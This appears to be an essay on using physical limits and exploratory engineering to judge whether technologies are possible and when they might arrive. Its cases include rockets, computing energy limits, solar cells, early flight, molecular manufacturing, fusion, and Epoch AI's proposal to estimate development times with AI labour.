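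Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) credits Tsiolkovsky with showing, 41 years before a rocket reached space, that liquid fuels could power a rocket to space and gunpowder could not. The table supports this for gunpowder as people then used it. But an ordinary powder rocket turned only 2 per cent of the powder's heat into motion of the gas, so the gas's energy could rise by up to a factor of 50. Its speed could rise by a factor of about 7, since energy rises with the square of speed. Goddard's best firing converted 64 per cent of the heat. Large solid-fuel boosters now reach exhaust speeds of about 2.3 kilometres per second, according to the Australian Space Academy's *Rocket Science*, and Aerospace America's *The Origins of Liquid-Fueled Rockets* dates the first solid rockets able to reach space to the 1960s.

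Hydrogen engines have much less room for improvement. Their exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second could rise by a factor of 1.3 at most. Anyone who predicts a chemical rocket that reaches orbit with a mass ratio of 3 is assuming an exhaust speed of 8.6 kilometres per second, which would require more than twice the energy that hydrogen and oxygen contain.

A rocket launched from the ground needs enough thrust to lift its weight as well as a high exhaust speed. Ion engines expel charged atoms at about 30 kilometres per second, which would give a mass ratio of less than 1.4, but their thrust is far smaller than their weight, so they can't leave the ground. Tsiolkovsky worked out the borderline case, in which thrust equals weight and the rocket hovers until its propellant runs out, however much it carries. If the thrust is ten times the weight, a rocket climbing straight up loses only a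 tenth of its speed to gravity. Campbell's low acceleration put his Moon rocket close to the hovering case.

The 1903 paper also contains a bad extrapolation. Tsiolkovsky had noticed that lighter elements usually release more energy when they combine, and he expected undiscovered elements lighter than hydrogen to release far more. No such elements exist. His figure of 5,700 metres per second has held up because he derived it from a measured heat and the conservation of energy, whereas no physical law supported the trend he extrapolated.

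### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy a computer must use to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so that two possible states become one. This reduces the bit's disorder, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the disorder of the surroundings to increase by at least as much. The computer must therefore release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

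The room for improvement in energy efficiency depends on which operation a forecaster compares with Landauer's limit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of one switching event in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that switching a complete logic gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the limit, and that fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, nearly two billion times the limit. Most of the energy in the fetch goes into charging wires, and no physical law requires the wires to be that long.

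Ho and colleagues also calculated how far the present type of chip, known as CMOS, could improve. A transistor that switched at Landauer's limit would flip at random from the heat around it, so they assumed 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They then assumed that one arithmetic operation on 4-bit numbers takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. Multiplying the two ranges gives between 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, before adding the energy needed to charge the wires and the current that leaks through idle transistors. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, which is about 200 times better than the processors of 2023. (They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor of ln 2, but the slip is far too small to matter beside ranges this wide.)

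The limit from Landauer's principle alone is much further away. According to *Scenarios and branch points*, an operation on N-bit numbers destroys between N and N log N bits. For 4-bit numbers, this is 4 to 8 bits, and erasing them takes at least 1.1 to 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The processors of 2023 could become about 200 times more energy-efficient if engineers kept to CMOS, and two to four million times if only Landauer's limit applied. A forecast for the next ten years of ordinary chips should use the figure of 200, because the larger figure assumes a replacement for CMOS, which forecasters should name if they rely on it.

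Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run every step backwards, and therefore never erased anything, could in principle use less energy. Cooling a chip from 300 K to 3 K makes the limit a hundred times lower, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K. The minimum energy for the chip and refrigerator together is therefore exactly the limit at 300 K.

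*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes a similar accounting error. Suppose a computer copies data into a memory already filled with zeros. This step is reversible, so the computer can store any amount of data this way while giving off almost no heat. But preparing the zeros took energy, and Landauer's limit reappears once that energy is counted.

### Solar cells and the limit that tandems pass

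A solar cell made of one material can use only photons, or particles of light, with more energy than a threshold called the material's band gap. Weaker photons pass through, and stronger ones lose their surplus energy as heat. The cell must also give off some light, because anything that absorbs light also emits it. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the limit these losses place on a cell's efficiency. For unconcentrated sunlight, the limit is highest at a band gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, where a perfect cell would turn 33.7 per cent of the light's energy into electricity.

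A tandem cell stacks one material on top of another. Suppose it receives two photons, one of 2.0 electronvolts and one of 1.2. A single cell with a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts could collect at most 1.34 of the combined 3.2, because the weaker photon would pass through. In a tandem with a top layer whose band gap is 1.7 and a bottom layer of silicon, whose band gap is 1.1, the top layer collects up to 1.7 from the stronger photon and the silicon up to 1.1 from the weaker one, for a total of 2.8. The Shockley–Queisser calculation still applies to each layer, but its result of 33.7 per cent assumes a single band gap, so it does not limit the tandem as a whole.

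| Type of cell | Ideal limit | Record by 2025 | Headroom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Silicon | 29.4% | 27.8% | 1.06 |
| One band gap, any material | 33.7% | 29.1% | 1.16 |
| Two band gaps | about 45% | 34.9% | 1.3 |
| Unlimited band gaps | about 68% | 39.5% | 1.7 |
| Unlimited band gaps, concentrated sunlight | about 87% | 47.6% | 1.8 |

The record of 34.9 per cent belongs to a cell with a perovskite layer on silicon (perovskites are a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit as thin films), and it exceeds the 33.7 per cent limit for any cell with one band gap. Silicon alone has a lower limit, partly because its band gap is not ideal and partly because some of its electrons pass their energy to other electrons instead of delivering it to the circuit. The last two rows compare real cells of three or four layers with an ideal cell of infinitely many, so much of their headroom would be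 very hard to use.

A solar cell with one band gap cannot convert more than 34 per cent of unconcentrated sunlight into electricity. Other solar cells can, and a forecast that no solar cell would ever exceed 34 per cent would already have been wrong. The limit for any heat engine running between the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K, and surroundings at 300 K is higher, at 95 per cent. This limit depends on almost no assumptions about the device, so it is of little help in predicting how a solar panel will perform.

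### Newcomb's two flying machines

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb used a correct law to reach a wrong conclusion about aircraft. In his September 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he asked readers to imagine two flying machines, identical except that one was twice as large in every dimension. The larger would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. Its engine, he argued, would have more than four times the power but less than eight. He concluded that the smallest machine would have the best chance, and he expected the first successful one to be made by a watchmaker and to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought a machine that could carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force".

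When a flying machine is enlarged without changing its shape, its weight grows faster than its wing area. But lift also rises with the square of speed. A machine doubled in every dimension has to carry twice as much weight on each square metre of wing, which it can do by flying 1.41 times as fast. A loaded Airbus A380 carries about 90 times as much weight per square metre of wing as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and it cruises about 18 times as fast in much thinner air.

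Flying faster takes more power. If drag remains the same fraction of weight, the larger machine needs 1.41 times as much power per kilogram. Newcomb was therefore right that size is a disadvantage, but to show that a man could not fly, he would have had to calculate the power required and compare it with what available engines could supply. The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, and Orville Wright's telegram home, printed in *The Achievement of Flight*, gave its average speed through the air as 31 miles per hour, or 13.9 metres per second. If drag was a seventh of the weight, roughly as in the brothers' 1902 glider, pulling the aeroplane along took about 6.6 kilowatts. With propellers that wasted a quarter of the engine's output, the engine had to supply 8.8 kilowatts, or 12 horsepower.

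The brothers' home-made petrol engine produced about that much. By then Charles Manly had built an engine of about 50 horsepower for a rival aircraft, and it weighed less than 100 kilograms with its cooling water. In *Re: Newcomb's paper*, Beaty (1999) recalls an analysis, without citing it, which found that even an efficient steam engine would have been enough. The Wrights needed no new metal either, since they built their machine from wood, cloth and wire.

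Newcomb treated other features of the design as fixed too. He assumed that a flying machine would fall as soon as its engine stopped, but Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides without an engine in Germany before his death in 1896. Newcomb also pointed out that the series of flying animals ends with the condor, which weighs much less than a man. But some extinct pterosaurs probably weighed 200 kilograms or more, and the weight a condor's muscles can lift doesn't determine what a petrol engine can lift.

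He repeated the scaling argument in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. A newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, presented it as a law of nature "which we are bound to accept". The next sentence gave the condition that the machine grows without any change in its model, but any designer was free to change the model.

Newcomb's 1901 article was partly right. He thought a steerable balloon might be possible but would be too bulky to compete with a train, which turned out to be largely true. He also objected to the argument that nothing is impossible because so many wonders have already happened. He noted that mathematicians had proved it impossible to construct a square equal in area to a given circle (the proof applies to ruler and compasses), and no later invention could change that.

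### Bickerton's nitroglycerine

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford, used an energy calculation to dismiss the idea of a rocket to the Moon. He wrote that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, and that a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive, contains fewer than 1,500. Even with nothing to carry, the explosive had less than a tenth of the energy it needed to escape.

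Bickerton's figures were accurate. *Rockets* (2011) gives the energy needed to leave the Earth as 62.6 million joules per kilogram, which is 14,960 calories per gram. But he assumed that the explosive itself had to escape. A rocket leaves its exhaust behind, so only the payload and the empty rocket need the full amount. If all the energy of the explosive went into the payload, ten kilograms of nitroglycerine could send one kilogram away from the Earth.

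A rocket needs more than that, because the exhaust carries off some of the energy. Nitroglycerine with 1,500 calories per gram has an ideal exhaust speed of about 3.5 kilometres per second. Escaping the Earth takes 11.2 kilometres per second, so the rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 24, or 23 kilograms of explosive for each kilogram that escapes, before allowing for gravity and air resistance on the way up. An energy calculation gives the same result. By Tsiolkovsky's formula, 44 per cent of the energy ends up in the rocket at this mass ratio, and ten kilograms' worth of energy divided by 0.44 is again about 23.

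Bickerton's test would also rule out rockets that work. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 16 million joules per kilogram of propellant, a quarter of the energy a kilogram needs to escape the Earth, yet this propellant has sent many spacecraft to other planets. He also had no reason to choose nitroglycerine, since a rocket needs energy rather than a violent explosion, and ordinary fuels burned with liquid oxygen release more energy per kilogram. Tsiolkovsky had published his figure for hydrogen 23 years earlier.

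### The *New York Times* on Goddard

On 13 January 1920, two days after the Smithsonian Institution released Goddard's report, a *New York Times* editorial accepted that his rocket might carry instruments high into the atmosphere. But the writer objected that beyond the air the rocket would have nothing to push against. He accused Goddard of not knowing the relation between action and reaction, which schools taught every day. *In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the editorial.

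The rocket pushes against its own exhaust. If a 100-kilogram rocket throws out a kilogram of gas at 2,000 metres per second, it gains about 20 metres per second, and the calculation does not involve the surrounding air. The editorial writer had treated the metal rocket as the whole system and looked outside it for something to push on. Even Tsiolkovsky was unsure about this in 1903, when he wrote that the exhaust might gain some support from the air. In fact, air pressure at the nozzle slightly reduces the thrust.

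Goddard had tested whether rockets work in a vacuum by firing his steel chambers in one and measuring their recoil. The exhaust speeds were much the same as in air. The results were in the report that the editorial mocked. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, the newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

Another critic thought the rocket would burn up like a meteor at 6.4 miles per second. Goddard replied in Scientific American that the rocket would travel at less than 2,000 feet per second for the first 20 miles, where most of the air is. It would reach 6.4 miles per second only above 700 miles, in an almost complete vacuum.

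### A checklist for claims of impossibility

These mistakes suggest four questions to ask when someone claims that a law of physics rules out a device.

1. Where is the boundary of the system? List everything that crosses it, including exhaust, heat and supplies that somebody prepared elsewhere, and check which parts have to end up where.
2. Which features of the design does the calculation hold fixed? Change the size, shape, speed and power source, and calculate again.
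3. Which premises can a designer drop? Remove them one at a time, and see whether the limit still follows from the law.
4. Does anything in nature already do it? If so, no law forbids it under the conditions in which nature does it.

The question about nature is often the quickest to answer, but people can read too much into the answer. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but not that a machine could carry a man. *Scenarios and branch points* puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. Nobody knows exactly how a calculation in the brain compares with one on a chip, so although the brain is good evidence that efficient thinking is possible, it is poor evidence of how many operations per joule a processor can reach.

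Finding a mistake in an argument that a device is impossible does not show that the device would work. With Bickerton's calculation corrected, for example, engineers would still have to build a rocket that weighs 24 times as much full as empty and does not explode in flight.

Tsiolkovsky was partly right to reject launching instruments into space from a cannon. Even without air resistance, a 300-metre barrel would have to accelerate a shell at about 1,000 times the acceleration due to gravity to send it to a height of 300 kilometres. This is a physical limit, because it follows from the length of the barrel and the speed of the shell, whatever the gun's design. No passenger could survive that acceleration. Tsiolkovsky also thought that hardly any instrument could, but that was only an engineering limit. In the Second World War, American factories made radio fuzes for artillery shells that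 withstood about 20,000 times the force of gravity, and in 1966 a gun in Arizona fired a projectile to a height of 180 kilometres.

### When the physical objection is right

In 2001 the British engineer Roger Shawyer began developing the EmDrive, a closed metal cone filled with microwaves. He claimed that the microwaves pushed harder on the wide end than on the narrow one, so the cone would move without throwing anything out. Physicists objected that this would violate the conservation of momentum. The objection resembles the one the *New York Times* made to Goddard's rocket, but it passes the checklist. Nothing leaves the cone to carry momentum away. Changing the cone's shape makes no difference, because the forces on all the walls, including the sloping sides, still add up to zero. Nothing in nature is known to propel itself this way.

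The premise that the cone has nothing outside to push on is harder to test by argument alone. In 2016 a NASA team led by Harold White reported a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt and suggested that the device might be pushing on the quantum vacuum, the faint activity that remains in empty space. The reported thrust was about 360 times that of a beam of light, which produces 0.0033 millinewtons per kilowatt.

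A thrust that large would also create energy from nothing. The power a force delivers is the force multiplied by the speed. At 833 kilometres per second, a steady thrust of 1.2 millinewtons adds kinetic energy at a rate of one kilowatt, which is all the power the device consumes. At any higher speed, the device would gain more energy than it used, and a generator driven by it could power it and have electricity left over. A light beam avoids this problem because its thrust per kilowatt is so small that it would break even only at the speed of light.

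In 2021 Martin Tajmar's group at the Dresden University of Technology built a copy of the device and at first measured an apparent thrust like NASA's. They traced it to heat expanding parts of the apparatus. When they hung the device differently, the thrust disappeared, and any remaining force was smaller than that of a light beam of the same power.

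## Showing that a design could work, and why that gives no date

A physical limit is an upper bound on what a technology can do. A forecaster can find a lower bound by describing one device in enough detail to show that it would work. For example, a sound design for a solar cell that converts 40 per cent of sunlight into electricity proves that the best possible cell converts at least 40 per cent. Exploratory engineering applies this reasoning to devices that nobody has the tools to build yet. It can show decades in advance that a technology is possible, but it can't give a date, because it describes the finished device and leaves out most of the tools, experiments and money needed to build it.

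### How to analyse a machine nobody can build

The analysis should use only well-tested science. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and accurate long-range weather forecasts because they would need a theory that nobody has. A rocket to the Moon met this standard in 1903, since Konstantin Tsiolkovsky needed only known mechanics and chemistry to analyze it.

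Designers can often prove that a part will work without knowing exactly how it will behave. For a rod, they need to show that its strength exceeds its load. Drexler, as quoted by Farnam Street, advises adding a 50 per cent margin of safety when predictions may be wrong by 10 per cent, and then moving on. Suppose a rod has a calculated load of 100 newtons and a calculated strength of 150, and either figure could be out by 10 per cent. In the worst case the load is 110 and the strength 135, so the rod holds. If the calculated strength were 115, the actual strength could be as low as 103.5, and the rod might break under a load of 110.

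It also helps to choose a design that is easy to analyse rather than one that would perform best. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a computer made of tiny sliding rods. Electronic computers of that size might well be faster, but the motion of a stiff rod is easier to calculate. The rod design is good enough to set a lower bound on performance, and a better design would only raise it.

The case that a design could work is stronger when each part can be built in several ways. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) repeats an example of Drexler's in which a machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a pump. Each subsystem can be built in ten ways, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail for a given subsystem is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the chance that all five subsystems have at least one option that works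 is about 0.999⁵, or 99.5 per cent. With only one option for each subsystem, it would be about 3 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the options being independent. If they all rely on the same untested kind of chemistry, and that chemistry has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the machine's chance of working cannot exceed 70 per cent, however many options there are. A forecaster should therefore look for premises that the options share before multiplying probabilities. The calculation also assumes that any working motor is compatible with any working pump.

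### Clarke's relay satellites

In October 1945 Arthur C. Clarke published a plan in the magazine *Wireless World* for relaying radio and television around the world with three satellites. Each would stay above a fixed point on the equator by circling the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, which is 23 hours 56 minutes, or 86,164 seconds. In a circular orbit, gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the satellite on its path:

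GM/r² = 4π²r/T²

Here r is the distance from the Earth's centre, T is the time for one orbit, and GM, the gravitational constant multiplied by the Earth's mass, is 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s². Solving for r gives:

r = (GM × T² ÷ 4π²)^(1/3) = (3.986 × 10¹⁴ × 86,164² ÷ 39.48)^(1/3) = 4.216 × 10⁷ metres

The satellite must therefore orbit about 42,160 kilometres from the Earth's centre. Using exactly 24 hours would change the answer by only about 80 kilometres.

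Geometry determines how many satellites are needed. A satellite at this distance covers 81 degrees of the equator in each direction, or 162 degrees in all. Two satellites on opposite sides of the Earth would leave two gaps of about 18 degrees, and the Earth would block the signal between them. Three cover the whole equator with plenty of overlap. The straight line between any two of them passes 21,080 kilometres from the Earth's centre, more than three times the Earth's radius, so they can relay signals to one another. The regions within about 9 degrees of the poles are out of view.

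Clarke was right about the orbit, the coverage and the use of sunlight for power. But he imagined large space stations with crews, partly because people had to replace the radio valves of 1945 when they failed. He did not foresee the transistor, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947, or the practical silicon solar cell of 1954. These made small, uncrewed satellites possible. Syncom 3, the first geostationary satellite, weighed about 39 kilograms in orbit. Clarke also underestimated the competition from undersea cables, which now carry nearly all data between continents.

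In a letter to the same magazine in February 1945, Clarke had suggested that such satellites were perhaps half a century away. Syncom 3 reached orbit in 1964, and Epoch AI credits him with being about 19 years ahead. His design was sound, but he was too pessimistic about the date. If satellites had needed crews, they would probably have taken much longer.

### The argument for molecular manufacturing

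Drexler's proposal, molecular manufacturing, is a much harder case. He wants to build large objects by moving reactive molecules into place mechanically, so that each one bonds at a chosen site. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid and can react wherever they meet. Drexler's factories would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring them together, then join small parts into larger ones until the product was big enough to hold.

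*Nanosystems* starts from the physics of small machines, works up through bearings, motors and computers to a complete factory, and only then considers how present tools could lead to one. According to a review by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, the factory's claimed performance includes more than a million operations per second from each device, a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and enough output to double the factory's own equipment in the same time.

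One obvious worry is that heat makes everything at this scale vibrate. For an arm of stiffness k_s, the typical distance it strays from its target is:

σ = √(kT/k_s)

At room temperature kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so thermal motion typically moves an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre by about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose neighbouring sites are 0.25 nanometres apart, so that the arm hits the wrong one if it strays by more than 0.125 nanometres. That is about six times the typical distance and happens roughly once in a billion operations. A part with a million atoms would then come out perfect 99.9 per cent of the time. At half the stiffness, the arm would miss about once in 70,000 operations, and a perfect part would be almost impossible. The designer therefore only needs to know that the stiffness is comfortably above the level at which errors become serious.

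The speed claim passes a similar check. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms, and a single device adding a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to place them. A factory with 5 × 10¹⁵ devices could do it in 10,000 seconds. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the book's design for an assembler arm at four million atoms. At that size, all the devices together would weigh 0.4 grams, which leaves plenty of room for everything else in the factory.

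The book also claims that a logic gate could use less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switch. This is below Landauer's limit for erasing a bit at room temperature, so it is possible only if the gate switches without erasing anything.

These calculations do not show whether a molecule in the right place will form the right bond. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that it usually would not.

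### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Smalley considered how soon Drexler's machines would arrive and concluded, "The simple answer is never." He argued that an ordinary reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a space about a nanometre across. A machine would need a finger to control each atom, but the fingers are made of atoms too and would not all fit. He called this the fat fingers problem. His sticky fingers problem was that an atom would bond to the finger moving it, so the machine often could not release it in the right place.

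Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed with three further replies. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds to one another. To deal with stickiness, one of his proposed tools would push a carbon-carrying molecule into a bond on the workpiece, twist by 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds to the tool, and pull to break the other.

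In their book, Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions involve only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. The ribosome, which makes proteins in living cells, is an even stronger counterexample. It joins molecules in a programmed order without the fat-fingers or sticky-fingers problem. Smalley's two problems therefore cannot rule out all positional chemistry.

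Smalley then changed his argument. If Drexler's machines worked like enzymes and ribosomes, he wrote, they would need water, and so could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes and would work dry. Mechanical control, he said, would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping reactive molecules apart until they were needed. If a reaction gave the wrong product, a designer could change the conditions or choose another product.

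Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". He thought that controlling a reaction would take something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in. He overstated the role of water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that many enzymes also work in organic solvents. But he was right to ask how long the list was, because Drexler needed a set of reactions that worked almost every time and together could make a useful machine. Chemists could use calculations to find candidates, but they could learn how reliable those reactions were only by experiment.

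Freitas and Merkle point out that one workable design would prove the technology feasible, while proving it impossible would require ruling out every design. Smalley had not done that, but Drexler had not yet demonstrated the chemistry he needed.

### What reviewers and experimenters found

Congress asked the US National Academies to review the field. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), found no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency such factories would eventually reach. The committee could not judge feasibility with confidence because so few of the key ideas had been tested. It added that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". It recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to something measurable.

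Richard Jones, a physicist and critic of Drexler's approach, reached a similar view of the book. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, published on Soft Machines, he calls it careful, with no obvious errors or breaches of physical law, but he sees serious difficulties in carrying out its proposals.

Rintamaki divides the remaining work into five steps: using mechanical force to make chemical bonds, building a three-dimensional structure that way, making a motor, making an assembler, and making an object large enough to see. Experimenters have taken the first step. In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003 a Japanese group working at 78 K used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a complete set of tools for diamond, but as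 of 2024 Rintamaki knew of no published experiments following it up. Nobody had made a motor by this method either.

In July 2026, Epoch AI listed molecular manufacturing among the future technologies whose difficulty forecasters needed to estimate. Supporters of the technology have not built even a simple version in more than thirty years, though critics have found no law of physics that forbids it. This slow progress is some evidence that the work is hard, but it would be stronger evidence if laboratories had spent heavily on the goal, since most nanotechnology funding went to other research.

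### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and thinks little in it is likely to be very wrong. But in *My Critique Of Drexler* he argues that its method reveals little about how fast technology will progress. The book's conclusions are consistent with technology improving at its present rate and reaching the limits Drexler describes in a few centuries, or slowing to a tenth of that rate and taking millennia. Drexler expected the technology to arrive suddenly, and perhaps soon, but Hanson found no argument for this beyond the fact that a finished factory would work fast.

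Hanson roughly guessed that the field had gone 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, and that one to three centuries remained. At the same pace, the rest would take 63 years if the field had gone 30 per cent of the way and 243 years if it had gone 10 per cent, a slightly earlier range than his. The estimate also depends on what counts as 10 per cent of the way, which he did not define, and on the pace staying the same. One reader objected that machine intelligence could speed it up.

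Supporters who tried to give a date ran into the same problem. Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years had passed between the first hand-operated machine that could copy itself, in 1957, and the first automatic one, in 2002. They added 45 years to the early 1970s, when researchers first reassembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas, and got 2015 to 2019 for the first molecular assembler. Nothing in the design of an assembler connects it to the amoeba experiment or the self-copying machines, and no assembler had been built by 2019.

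Drexler and his colleague Chris Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in about 2015 that a powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts Open Philanthropy interviewed thought it was further away. The decade is over, but neither condition was met, so nobody can say whether the forecast was right. Drexler had warned in an article for the Oxford Martin School that the path "will not be short".

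### Fusion

Fusion power has a clearer target than molecular manufacturing and has received far more money, but forecasts of its arrival have been no more reliable. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel in a fusion reactor must be for the reactor to produce as much energy as it takes to heat the fuel. A stricter version of his criterion gives the conditions for ignition, when the fuel keeps itself hot.

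The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, but a neutron carries most of this away, and only 3.5 million stay behind to heat the fuel. With n fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, the heating power per cubic metre is (n²/4)⟨σv⟩E, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature and E is the energy that stays behind. The nuclei and their electrons hold 3nkT of heat. If this leaks away in a time τ, the loss is 3nkT/τ. Heating must at least equal loss, so:

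nτ ≥ 12kT/(⟨σv⟩E)

At about 170 million degrees, ⟨σv⟩ is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² m³/s, and nτ must be at least 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A reactor that holds its fuel with magnets might have 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, and would need to keep its heat for two seconds. A laser can compress a pellet to about 2 × 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre, so ten trillionths of a second is enough. In practice, further losses make both times longer. The criterion gives engineers a fixed target but does not indicate how long they will take to reach it.

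In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a fusion plan in which the date of a demonstration power plant depended on funding. The plant would run in about 1990 with the most money the programme could use effectively, in about 2005 with moderate growth in funding, and never if spending stayed level. Spending soon fell below the levels for which the plan gave a date, and nobody built the plant.

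Nobody tested what would have happened with the money the plan called for, so it does not show that money was the only obstacle, although supporters of fusion often cite it as proof. In the early 1980s, researchers found that tokamaks, the leading type of magnetic reactor, lost heat faster as they were heated more strongly, which the planners had not allowed for. The National Ignition Facility in California did get its funding and opened in 2009. Its managers hoped for ignition by 2012, but no experiment there produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered until 5 December 2022.

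That experiment produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy from 2.05 million joules of laser light, a gain of 1.5. The laser took about 300 million joules from the grid, about a hundred times the output. If a power plant with the same laser turned 40 per cent of its fusion energy into electricity, it would need a gain of about 370 just to run the laser. With a laser that was 10 per cent efficient, a gain of 25 would be enough. The facility's best gain by 2025 was about 4. A plant would also need to fire several times a second, while the facility fires about once a day at most. The 2022 result proved that laboratory ignition was possible, but most of the technology for a power plant had yet to be developed.

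The leading projects' schedules had slipped too. In 2006 the partners in ITER, a large international tokamak in France, expected to start it in 2016. Their 2024 schedule has research beginning in 2034 and full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, planned in 2021 to run its SPARC tokamak in 2025, but by 2025 it was aiming for 2027. Helion, a company in Washington state, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant by 2028. Going into 2026, no leading project was promising customers electricity before 2028.

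SPARC could still overtake ITER, because it uses newer superconductors that make stronger magnets. Other things being equal, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is 12.2 teslas and ITER's is 5.3, which raises the power per cubic metre by a factor of 28 and allows a much smaller machine. As with Clarke's satellites, an invention that the original designers did not have may bring the date forward.

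### Estimating development time with AI labour

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to add time estimates to exploratory engineering. Some AI researchers expect that within a year or two of automating AI research, AI systems will develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Epoch AI thinks people have studied how capable the AI might become much more carefully than how hard these technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, defining it precisely, and stating assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control. The next step is to estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need.

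The only public example it could name is Damon Binder's work on solar power. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks. Ten doublings would multiply its capacity by about a thousand, which would take 40 weeks if it doubled every four weeks and ten years if it doubled once a year. The result depends on the doubling time, so a reader who doubts it can look for whatever would slow the doubling, such as a shortage of materials. The estimate assumes abundant robot labour and does not cover how long it would take to get the robots.

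Epoch AI contrasts this with earlier work on probes that copy themselves, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They combined a probe design from the 1980s with a procedure for taking planets apart, and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. Their analysis covers the physics in detail, but does not calculate how much sooner AI workers could make the project possible. Epoch AI wants researchers to vary the AI assumptions and see how the answer changes.

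Suppose a new kind of reactor would normally take 20 years to develop, with 8 years of design and analysis and 12 of building and testing. If AI workers did the design and analysis a hundred times faster, the total would fall only to about 12.1 years. If robots also halved the time for building and testing, it would fall to about 6.1 years. A forecaster who assumed that the whole project went a hundred times faster would predict about ten weeks. How the 20 years divide between the two stages matters more here than whether the AI is a hundred or a thousand times faster. Better analysis might also shorten the building and testing by reducing the number of tests needed.

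Epoch AI argues that a forecast can start with AI that merely matches top human experts, so it does not need to predict what a superintelligent AI would do. If a billion such workers could develop a technology in a few years, a billion more capable ones could do so at least as quickly. This gives a reasonable upper bound on the time, but only if the more capable workers have the same equipment and permission to use it. It gives no lower bound, because a task that is too slow for human-level workers may be quick for better ones.

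### Forgotten failures

Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are the usual examples of successful exploratory engineering. Epoch AI uses both, and admits that it chose them to illustrate its point and that the full record might look much worse. But an unbuilt design isn't necessarily a failure, because it might work if somebody built it.

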